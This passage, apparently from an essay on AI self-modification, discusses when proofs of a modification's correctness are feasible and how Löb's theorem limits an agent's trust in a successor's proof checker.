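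Reducing the work needed for proofs helps most with modifications whose correctness has an exact definition. A commenter in the 2013 discussion gave the example of an AI that replaces a slow sorting method with a faster one. The AI only needs to prove that both methods always give the same result, and this proof doesn't involve the soundness of its theory. Proving that a new tool will improve a coding agent is much harder. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the effect depends on how the underlying language model was trained and on the tasks the agent encounters. A proof would need an exact description of both, and "better at programming" has no mathematically precise definition.

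Löb's theorem applies no matter how easy it becomes to produce proofs. In both projects, a computer checked the finished proof, and A1 can likewise check any proof that A0 shows it. Neither project needed a proof that every statement the checker will ever accept is true.

Proofs that take little computation make it easier to keep checking. If a successor can supply a proof with every action it proposes, the first agent can still decide whether to take it, as in Weaver's suggestion that the second agent should think but not act. This works as long as the first agent keeps its checker. If it wants to switch to a checker for a stronger theory and rely on whatever the new one accepts, it needs to prove that the stronger theory is sound, which it can't do in its own theory.
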